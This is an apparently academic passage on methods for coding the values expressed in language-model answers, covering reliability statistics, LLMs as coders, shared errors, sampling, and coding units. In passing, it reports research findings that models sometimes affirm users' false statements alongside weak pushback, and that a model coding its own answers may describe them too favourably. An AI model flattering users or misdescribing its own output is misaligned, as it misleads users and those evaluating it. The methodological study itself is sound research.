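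Many studies report agreement between repeated runs of one model. Suppose a model codes the driving answer ten times and produces Coder 2's codes each time, with four sentences coded as safety and three as autonomy. Alpha across the runs is 1, so the coding is perfectly stable, but the ten runs are no better evidence than one that the driving assessment serves safety and not autonomy.

Real models show the same pattern. According to Marston and colleagues, the configurations that reached an alpha of 0.80 were consistent across seven runs. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, still differed from the human standard about 18% of the time, and averaging its runs would not have corrected those differences.

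Stability can still help identify weak coders. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared hundreds of combinations of model and prompt. Combinations that gave similar ratings on repeated runs or with reworded prompts also tended to be better at identifying depression (correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8). Agreement among the separate symptom ratings within a single run was almost unrelated to accuracy. A researcher can therefore reject a model whose codes change when the manual is slightly reworded, but stable codes aren't enough reason to accept one.

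Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than stability, the consistency of one model's labels across repeated runs, because it shows that a result doesn't depend on a single model. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026) measured both in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*. Three models from different developers labelled 1,126 mathematical, legal and everyday arguments by their structure, such as inference, analogy or contradiction. Each model labelled every argument three times.

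| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One model gives the same label in all three runs | 81.1–89.1% of arguments |
| All three models agree on their most frequent label | 79.2% of arguments |
| Alpha over all nine labels | 0.712 |

The alpha of 0.712 combines agreement between runs of the same model with agreement between different models. Nine labels make 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs both labels come from the same model. If models agree with themselves more than with each other, as one would expect, alpha for different models alone would be somewhat lower. Calculating alpha separately for runs and for models would be better.

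Soares de Lima and colleagues state that these measures concern consistency, not correctness. They also ran a small validity test using expert labels that the models never saw. A lawyer who argues that an earlier case does not apply is comparing cases, so the argument should count as analogy. The models labelled 11 of 22 such passages "analogy", compared with 4 of 79 passages that cited earlier cases as authority. The labels therefore reflect more than the presence of citations. But the models gave another label to half of the passages that should have been analogies, which readers could not have detected from the alpha of 0.712.

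Models can also agree on the same mistake. In one part of the translation data, most translations were in standard Arabic although the task called for Egyptian Arabic. Human annotators gave these a score of zero, as their instructions required. The models had the same instruction but consistently gave them high scores, which Almaghout and colleagues attribute to standard Arabic being more common in training data. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed the error.

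Shared errors reduce how much each additional model is worth. For k coders whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent coders is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Labels from several models need the same correction as sentences from one answer, because they are not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled the same 1,000 items with an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the developer, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

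Human coders can share errors, so their judgment should not always be final. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained coders and five models apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI system. The human coders' sets of codes overlapped with each other by 52% on average, and the models' sets overlapped with the humans' by only 30%, which would usually be taken to mean that the models were worse. But an expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the human coders agreed with each other on a reading that the expert rejected in favour of the model's. With only one expert, the study can't establish who was right, but it shows that distance from human coders is a doubtful measure of quality when those coders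 disagree so much.

### Whether two models are independent coders

Krippendorff's rule that coders must not confer prevents agreement that comes only from one coder persuading the other, but it does not require coders to have nothing in common. Human coders usually share a language and often an education, and the condition that another team could find similar coders assumes that coders' backgrounds matter.

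Two runs of one model meet the rule against conferring if each starts afresh and neither sees the other's output. But they are closer to one person coding the same text twice, which tests stability. If both runs always make the same errors, the correlation between their errors is 1 and they are worth one coder. Two models from different developers are closer to two separate coders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between different models' errors, which would make a pair worth about 1.6 independent coders. For two models that differed only in their training seed, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, or about 1.5 coders. Those models were choosing the better of two answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to value coding.

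Liu and colleagues sent each message to a model separately and write that this ensured independent results. Doing so prevents the code for one message from affecting the next, which matters for recording units, but it does not make two models independent of each other.

Agreement between models is therefore reasonable evidence that another laboratory using another model would get similar data, but weak evidence that people reading the same manual would. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two leading models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.60, while the human readers reached only 0.17 with each other and no model exceeded 0.26 with the professional annotators. Kappa can't show whether the models applied the scheme better than people did or shared an interpretation that people don't. If a study is about how users understand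 an answer, human readers have to be able to reproduce its codes.

Having a model code its own answers can also bias the coding, even in a fresh session. If the model associates driving assessments with safety, that association may shape both the advice and the code. The model may also describe its answers too favourably, for example as balancing two values when they favour one. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models credit different nations, avoided this by having each answer coded by a model that had not written it.

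A researcher can also measure the effect by having two models code each other's answers as well as their own. Suppose Model A codes autonomy as prevailing in 65% of its own answers and 55% of Model B's, while Model B codes it as prevailing in 50% of Model A's answers and 45% of its own. Model A's figure is higher for both sets, by 15 points for its own answers and 10 for Model B's. The five-point difference between these gaps suggests that at least one model codes its own answers differently from the other model's. The researcher would need a third coder, preferably human, to find out which.

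### Testing boundaries and labels separately

A single score for the finished coding can't show whether a model divided the text badly or misunderstood the codes. *SpanUQ* (2026), which marks doubtful passages in model answers, used two checks. The researchers checked the boundaries themselves, and five outside annotators then judged whether highlighted passages were factually correct, with the whole answer in view. The annotators' judgments agreed with the system's labels at a kappa of 0.62, but this second check could not reveal passages that the system had failed to mark.

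The proposed design below extends this to value trade-offs. Two people and the model work independently on the same random sample of answers that were not used to revise the manual.

| Test | What each coder receives | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | An unmarked answer and the rules for dividing it, without the value codes | Boundary similarity (B), or kappa with the base stated |
| Labels | The same answer, in one division that the two people have settled | Alpha for each value and for "safety overrides autonomy" |
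| Whole procedure | Another unmarked answer, with all the rules | Share of answers with the same prevailing value |

For each test, the researcher first compares the two people with each other, then the model with each of them. If the people disagree, the manual needs revising and the model's score means little. If they agree and the model differs, the fault is probably in the model or its prompt. The people have to decide on the division for the second test without seeing the model's version, which could influence them.

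The third test is necessary because small errors in boundaries and labels can combine to reverse a close result. It also needs the most answers. With 100 answers and 80% agreement on the prevailing value, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points.

When the two people disagree, how the disagreement is settled can affect the standard. In *TenetBench* (2026), a test based on professional codes of ethics, one share calculated from the human labels was 13.6% when an adjudicator decided and 18.9% when the majority did. Researchers should therefore keep each person's original codes and choose the rule for settling disagreements in advance.

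A second expert can then compare the human and model codings without knowing which is which, as in Liu and colleagues' study. The expert should also see some segments on which everyone agreed, because errors that people and models share appear only there. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to choose further texts for people to review. These texts help improve the manual, but researchers have to report them separately because they are harder than average and would make the coding look worse than it is.

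For answers that are still open to two readings, Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range instead of forcing a choice. Suppose that in 1,000 answers where one of two values must prevail, autonomy clearly prevails in 540, safety in 310, and 150 could go either way. Autonomy's share is then between 54%, if all the doubtful answers are counted as safety, and 69%, if they are all counted as autonomy, so it has a majority in either case. If autonomy had clearly prevailed in only 450 answers and safety in 400, the range would be 45% to 60%, and it would be unclear which value usually comes first.

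## How model answers differ from the texts content analysis was built on

Most studies of the values in model answers avoid the problem of boundaries by coding a whole answer or conversation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, used Claude to name the values Claude had expressed in 308,210 conversations with the public. Anthropic's July 2026 successor, *Claude's values across models and languages*, replaced these free-form labels with a fixed list. According to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the list, and Anthropic checked the labels by hand and with 800 translated conversations.

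Other researchers write prompts that force values into conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 such prompts. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,440. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also score whole answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, however, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) keep only the decision an answer reaches.

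| Study | Recording unit | What the coder sees | Codes | Check on the codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Conversation | The full transcript | Any values, in one to four words each | Reviewers accepted 98.8% of the results for 80 conversations |
| Anthropic | Conversation | The conversation | 339 values, present or absent | Manual review and a translation test |
| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Answer | The answer and a scale written for that prompt | 0 to 6 on each of two values | Kappa of 0.42, but for a different judgment |
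| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Answer | The answer, for one value at a time | Strength from 1 to 6, stance from −2 to +2 | Correlations of 0.74 to 0.80 among two models and three people |
| *Constitutional Value Potentials* | Answer | The request, the answer and two definitions | A separate score for each of two values | A second set of instructions kept 98.6% of the binary labels |
| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Answer | The answer to one scenario | 1 to 6 on each of six values | Correlation of 0.48 between people and a model |
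| Chandak and colleagues | Decision | The answer | One of two recommendations | The model and a person matched on all 50 answers checked |

The figures in the last column are not comparable. Huang and colleagues' reviewers judged whether Claude's labels were acceptable, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether independent coders would agree. Accepting a label is much easier than choosing the same one independently. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, at least one of two human coders chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, but the two coders chose the same label for only 62.4%. The kappa of 0.42 measures how far three models agreed on whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, not how far they agreed about values.

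Correlations can also make agreement look better than it is, because they ignore differences in level. If one coder always scores an answer two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. In *SWE-chat*, a study of programmers working with AI agents (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), two people rated the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100. Their rankings correlated at 0.76, but a coefficient that also penalises differences in level was only 0.50.

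*SWE-chat* also codes single user messages, which shows that one study can use several recording units and give each code the context it needs. The model that labelled the full dataset received only the message's text when coding what the user was asking for, but it received the whole conversation up to that point when coding whether the user was pushing back against the agent's work. Kappa between two people was 0.71 for the request, 0.83 for pushback, and 0.66 for the type of user, which is coded once for the whole session. The codes differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show that smaller units are more reliable.

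Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Proactivity*, estimated the mental effort that conversations with GPT-4o required of 34 finance professionals working on a valuation. They scored each message, but also used a less familiar unit: each participant's work on each subtask, which could involve passages from anywhere in the transcript. A study of trade-offs could similarly group all the passages in an answer that concern one conflict. In the driving answer, that would join the father's right to a say in sentence 2 to the condition in sentence 9.

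### The same prompt can produce another answer

A newspaper editorial has one published version, so a researcher who codes it has coded all there is. A model asked the question about the car keys again will probably write a different answer. It might put the lifts before the driving assessment or leave out the advice to tell the father. The sampling unit is therefore one of the answers the model could give to a prompt, and a single answer can't show how often the model would favour autonomy if many users asked the same thing.

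Suppose a model puts autonomy first in 80% of its answers to a prompt. Three sampled answers will all put the same value first about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), so a researcher who samples only three could easily conclude that the model never varies. Ten sampled answers would all put autonomy first only about 11% of the time.

Coding another answer to the same prompt takes as much work as coding an answer to a new prompt. Suppose a researcher can code 100 answers and wants to know how often autonomy prevails across a population of prompts, where the true share is 50%. The margin of error depends on how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between answers to the same prompt.

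| How the model behaves | One draw from each of 100 prompts | Ten draws from each of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt always gives the same winner | ±10 points | ±31 points |
| Every prompt gives each winner half the time | ±10 points | ±10 points |

For estimating the overall share, new prompts are at least as good as repeated draws and can be much better. But single draws would give a result near 50% in both rows, so they can't distinguish a model that decides the same way each time on a given prompt, but differently across prompts, from one that chooses at random. Two draws from each of 50 prompts would distinguish them, because the pairs would always match in the first case and would match about half the time in the second. In the first case, though, the margin of error would be wider than with single draws, at about ±14 points.

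Chandak and colleagues' results are closer to the first row. They asked each of twelve models about 50 medical dilemmas, ten times per dilemma. Every dilemma had two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. For the typical model, at least nine of the ten answers made the same recommendation in 82% of the cases. Doctors were much less uniform, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of a panel of 25 chose the same recommendation. A model's consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the doctors were, so repeated answers from one model can't substitute for a range of professional opinion.

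This consistency may depend on the forced choice. The dilemmas leave no obvious third option and make it hard to defer the decision, whereas the driving answer postpones the choice until the father has taken a test. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, which used open requests, only 9,840 of 21,600 answers from one version of the model Qwen2.5 clearly favoured one of the two values. Researchers studying ordinary advice should therefore expect many answers that do not clearly favour either value. The number of sentences for each value probably also varies more between draws than the final recommendation does, though none of these studies measured this.

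Repeated draws also affect the testing of a coding manual. If researchers revise the manual using one answer about the car keys and test it on another draw from the same prompt, they are testing it on a problem they have already seen. *Constitutional Value Potentials* keeps all the answers to a request in the same part of the data, and the same rule would suit a manual's final test.

### Twelve sentences are not twelve observations

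Sentences from one answer tend to resemble each other, and the usual correction for this, mentioned earlier, has a short derivation. If each code has variance σ², the sum of n codes from one answer has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. If any two of the codes have a correlation of ρ, each covariance is ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second part is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. For answers of twelve sentences with a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The 1,200 codes from 100 such answers therefore carry as much information as about 279 independent ones. If half the sentences serve autonomy, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points.

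| Sample | Codes | Equivalent independent codes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers of 12 sentences | 1,200 | 279 |
| 100 answers of 24 sentences | 2,400 | 304 |
| 200 answers of 12 sentences | 2,400 | 558 |
| Ten answers of 12 sentences to each of ten prompts | 1,200 | 46 |

Doubling the length of the answers adds very little to the effective sample size, and 100 answers of any length can never be equivalent to more than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent codes. The last row assumes that sentences from different answers to the same prompt also correlate, at 0.2. Each sentence then correlates at 0.3 with the 11 others in its own answer and at 0.2 with the 108 in the other nine answers, so the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 + 108 × 0.2 = 25.9.

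The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. It could be much lower, or even negative, in answers that follow every point about autonomy with one about safety. It will also vary between pairs of sentences, since neighbouring sentences are more likely to belong to one argument. Similarly, Lepine and colleagues found that incoherence in one speaker's messages tended to persist over successive turns.

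Their study also suggests that the method of measurement, rather than the writer, can create correlation. They measured this persistence with a score that carried no memory of earlier turns, because a score with memory would have produced some of the persistence itself. A coder who reads the whole driving answer before coding each sentence has that kind of memory. If the coder settles doubtful cases by the answer's general drift, the codes will be more alike than the sentences are.

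A researcher can work out the margin of error without knowing the correlation or its cause. They calculate one figure per answer, such as the share of its sentences that serve autonomy, and measure how much the 100 figures vary. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30/√100, or 3 points, which again gives a margin of about ±6 points. With several draws from each prompt, the researcher would first average each prompt's draws and then compare the prompts.

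Real conversations can also be connected by a shared user or project. In *SWE-chat*, about 16% of the sessions come from a single software project, and 78% of the users contributed more than one session. Anyone sampling such data has to treat the user or the project as the outermost group.

### Length and layout vary between models

Newspapers also differ in style, but a study of one newspaper over time can mostly ignore that. Studies of model answers usually compare models, whose answers differ in length and layout as well as in values. Imagine that a second model gives the same advice about the car keys in three sentences:

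1. He has a right to a say, though driving now carries a risk of a crash.
2. Ask him how he feels, arrange a driving assessment, and line up lifts and deliveries.
3. If he fails and keeps driving, take the keys and tell him why.

If Coder 1 interprets each piece of advice as before but can now give a sentence several codes, autonomy and safety are each coded in two sentences and honesty in one. In the twelve-sentence version, autonomy was coded in five sentences and safety in two. A researcher comparing these counts would conclude that the first model gives more weight to autonomy, although both models give the same advice and put the same condition on taking the keys.

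Anthropic coded each value as present or absent in the whole conversation, so a value counts once even if it appears in several bullet points. Length still has some effect, because a longer answer has more opportunities to mention each value at least once. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but two models can still respond to the same request at very different lengths.

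The list of values in that study also covers style. It includes "brevity", and one of the study's four main dimensions runs from depth to brevity. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards depth by 0.23 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards brevity by 0.14. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, but similar in size to the differences in caution or warmth. A reader who wants to know whether one model protects users more than another can't tell how much of its extra caution comes with writing more.

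Zhang, Xiao and colleagues correct for style by subtracting each model's average score from all its scores. If one model scores 5 for safety and 3 for autonomy, and a more emphatic one scores 6 and 4, both end up with +1 and −1. This works when a style raises every score equally, but not when it raises one value's score more than the other's, as when a model writes a bullet point for each option and puts all the dangers into one sentence. The subtraction would also erase a real difference if the second model did express both values more strongly.

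Adjusting for length has a similar drawback. Some models may write longer answers because they add warnings, in which case the length partly results from the priority on safety, and adjusting for it would remove some of what the study is meant to measure. It seems safer to report results with and without the adjustment, and to ask each model for a second set of answers in a fixed format, such as one paragraph of 150 words. If a difference between models disappears in the fixed format, layout or length probably caused much of it. The condition in "If he fails and keeps driving" is less affected by this problem because it appears in both versions of the advice.

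### From an answer to the model behind it

Content analysts have usually wanted to learn about someone behind the text. When Lasswell's team compared a magazine's articles with the aims of Nazi propaganda, the court wanted to know what the magazine's founder was doing. A model's answer may reflect the user who chose the wording, the company that wrote the system prompt, the developer that trained the model, and perhaps some priority of the model's own. Whether models have values of their own is disputed, and coding the text more carefully won't settle it.

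Huang and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, whatever lies behind it. But they still had trouble with requests such as writing a prayer. Religious devotion clearly shapes the text, but it is doubtful that Claude holds that value, and they conclude that conversations alone can't fully reveal underlying values. The Decoder reports that Anthropic takes the same position on its later study, which describes patterns in answers without attributing values to Claude as an agent.

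Answers that a model gives in an assigned role are poor evidence about what its own priorities are, or whether it has any. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had ten models respond to value conflicts neutrally, as a supporter of one side, and as a supporter of the other. They compared ten values in each model, and in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score rose and fell with the assigned side. The values the models expressed therefore depended on the situation, but this doesn't show that the models have no values of their own, just as a lawyer's ability to argue either side of a case doesn't show that the lawyer has none.

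Another of their comparisons is harder to dismiss because it involved no assigned roles. The models first answered a questionnaire that described people with various values, then responded to concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. The choice of conflicts could explain part of this difference, but a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have predicted the models' concrete advice badly.

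Chandak and colleagues make the opposite case, that a model's decisions can reveal consistent priorities. Their codes belong to the available recommendations and not to passages in the answer. Physicians reviewed how each recommendation relates to autonomy, to the patient's benefit, to avoiding harm and to justice, with +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. The difference between the two recommendations on value v is Δᵥ, and the model's choices determine the weights w in

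log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = Σ wᵥΔᵥ

In the driving case, the first recommendation might be to wait for a failed test (+1 for autonomy, 0 for safety) and the second to take the keys now (−1 for autonomy, +1 for safety). The differences are 2 for autonomy and −1 for safety. With weights of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.6 for safety, the log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model should recommend waiting about 60% of the time. In ten of the twelve models, the weights differed significantly from each other, which suggests that these models did not treat the four values alike.

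This method avoids counting sentences, but it still depends on coders. When eight other physicians recoded the recommendations, their alpha was only 0.53. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician saw a value where another saw none. The two imaginary coders disagreed about the lifts and deliveries in the same way.

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Only the text is needed to show that an answer puts autonomy first until the father fails a test. Showing that the model usually does so requires many prompts and sampled answers under stated conditions. If the claim is that the model has a priority on autonomy, that priority should also predict its choices in conflicts, roles and formats not used to establish it. A similar distinction applies to older content analysis. Lasswell could use his percentages to describe a magazine's output, but not to determine what any of its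 writers believed. For a study of what advice users receive, it is enough to establish what the model usually does.

### Three ways to code the prevailing value

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides the strongest support for phrase-by-phrase coding. It studied how seven models respond to users who state something false. Coders could read the full answer as they marked phrases that refuted the false statement, questioned it indirectly, praised it or confirmed it. In 29.4% of the answers to requests for information, the model both pushed back and affirmed, which a single label such as "pushes back" would have hidden.

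The mixture affects what readers believe. In an experiment with 300 people, English and German speakers reliably became more doubtful of a false statement only when the answer refuted it outright. After indirect pushback, they rated the statement inaccurate only about 29% of the time. Chinese speakers showed a different pattern, so the result may not generalize. Pushback took up only two or three lines in answers that averaged 47, so readers could easily have missed it.

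The coding was also fairly reliable. For English, two coders reached a kappa of 0.82 by line and an F1 of 0.77 by phrase. For the other four languages, kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.89, but those coders started with labels that a lead annotator had suggested, which probably raised their agreement.

However, "is false" refutes a statement wherever it appears, while a phrase can put one value first only in comparison with something else, so the prevailing value depends on how parts of an answer relate to each other. Coder 1 coded five of the driving answer's twelve sentences as autonomy, but only sentence 9 determines what happens when autonomy conflicts with safety. *Pushback in a Haystack* also had to deal with relations, and sorted whole answers into types such as "affirmation followed by indirect pushback", which depend on the order of the phrases.

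Two variations on the driving answer show what each design can detect. In the first, the model advises taking the keys today and then lists the other steps. In the second, the lead-in tells the user to try each step only if the previous one has not solved the problem, and sentence 9 becomes "Take the keys". Coder 1 could give the original answer and both variations the same totals.

| Answer | Code for the whole answer | Totals by sentence | Code for taking the keys |
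|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Autonomy until he fails the test and keeps driving, then safety | autonomy 5, safety 2, honesty 1 | Safety overrides autonomy, if he fails and keeps driving |
| Keys first | Safety from the start | autonomy 5, safety 2, honesty 1 | Safety overrides autonomy |
| Condition in the lead-in | Autonomy until the milder steps fail, then safety | autonomy 5, safety 2, honesty 1 | Safety overrides autonomy |

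Coding only the whole answer separates the answer that takes the keys first from the other two, which is the distinction a study of prevailing values most needs. It also gives each answer one code, so sentences from the same answer can't inflate the sample. However, the researcher can't trace a disagreement between coders to a particular sentence. Two numerical scores would not help much either, because an answer that scores 4 out of 6 on both autonomy and safety may put a condition on taking the keys or refuse to choose.

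**Segment codes alone** give the same totals for all three answers, so the totals can't distinguish them. The override code separates the original from the answer that takes the keys first. But it gives the keys-first answer the same code as the answer with its condition in the lead-in, unless the researcher follows the link from the lead-in to the step. The researcher must also choose a rule for combining segment codes, and that choice can decide the result. In the original answer, autonomy prevails if the researcher counts sentences, but safety prevails if the researcher looks for an override. Neither rule recovers the actual advice, that autonomy comes first until the test, because it is implied by the order of the steps and not stated in any single sentence.

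**Researchers can code both units and record them separately.** One coder labels the whole answer and another labels the segments, or a language model does each task in a fresh session. The whole-answer code is the result, and the segment codes help explain it. If Coder 2 writes "safety" for the whole original answer but someone else has recorded the condition in sentence 9, the researcher knows to look at that sentence. A mismatch can also reveal a mistake in the segments, such as a condition that nobody linked to the step it limits.

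Assigning the segment codes and the whole-answer code separately matters because each could otherwise influence the other. A coder who has marked five sentences "autonomy" may feel bound to name autonomy as the prevailing value, and a coder who has already named it may mark doubtful sentences "autonomy" too. Calculating the whole-answer code from the segment totals would be worse, because the two could then never disagree.

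The main objection to this design is the extra work. A second pass takes little effort when a language model does the coding, but people still have to check both sets of codes. A study that only reports how often safety prevails could code every answer as a whole, and code segments only in a random sample and in the answers on which the whole-answer coders disagree. Another objection is that a researcher with two sets of codes can report whichever gives the more interesting result. To prevent this, the researcher has to decide before coding that the whole-answer code determines which value prevails. The researcher can then use the segment codes to report that, by Coder 1's count, the driving answer gives more sentences to autonomy than to any other value, without claiming that autonomy comes first.
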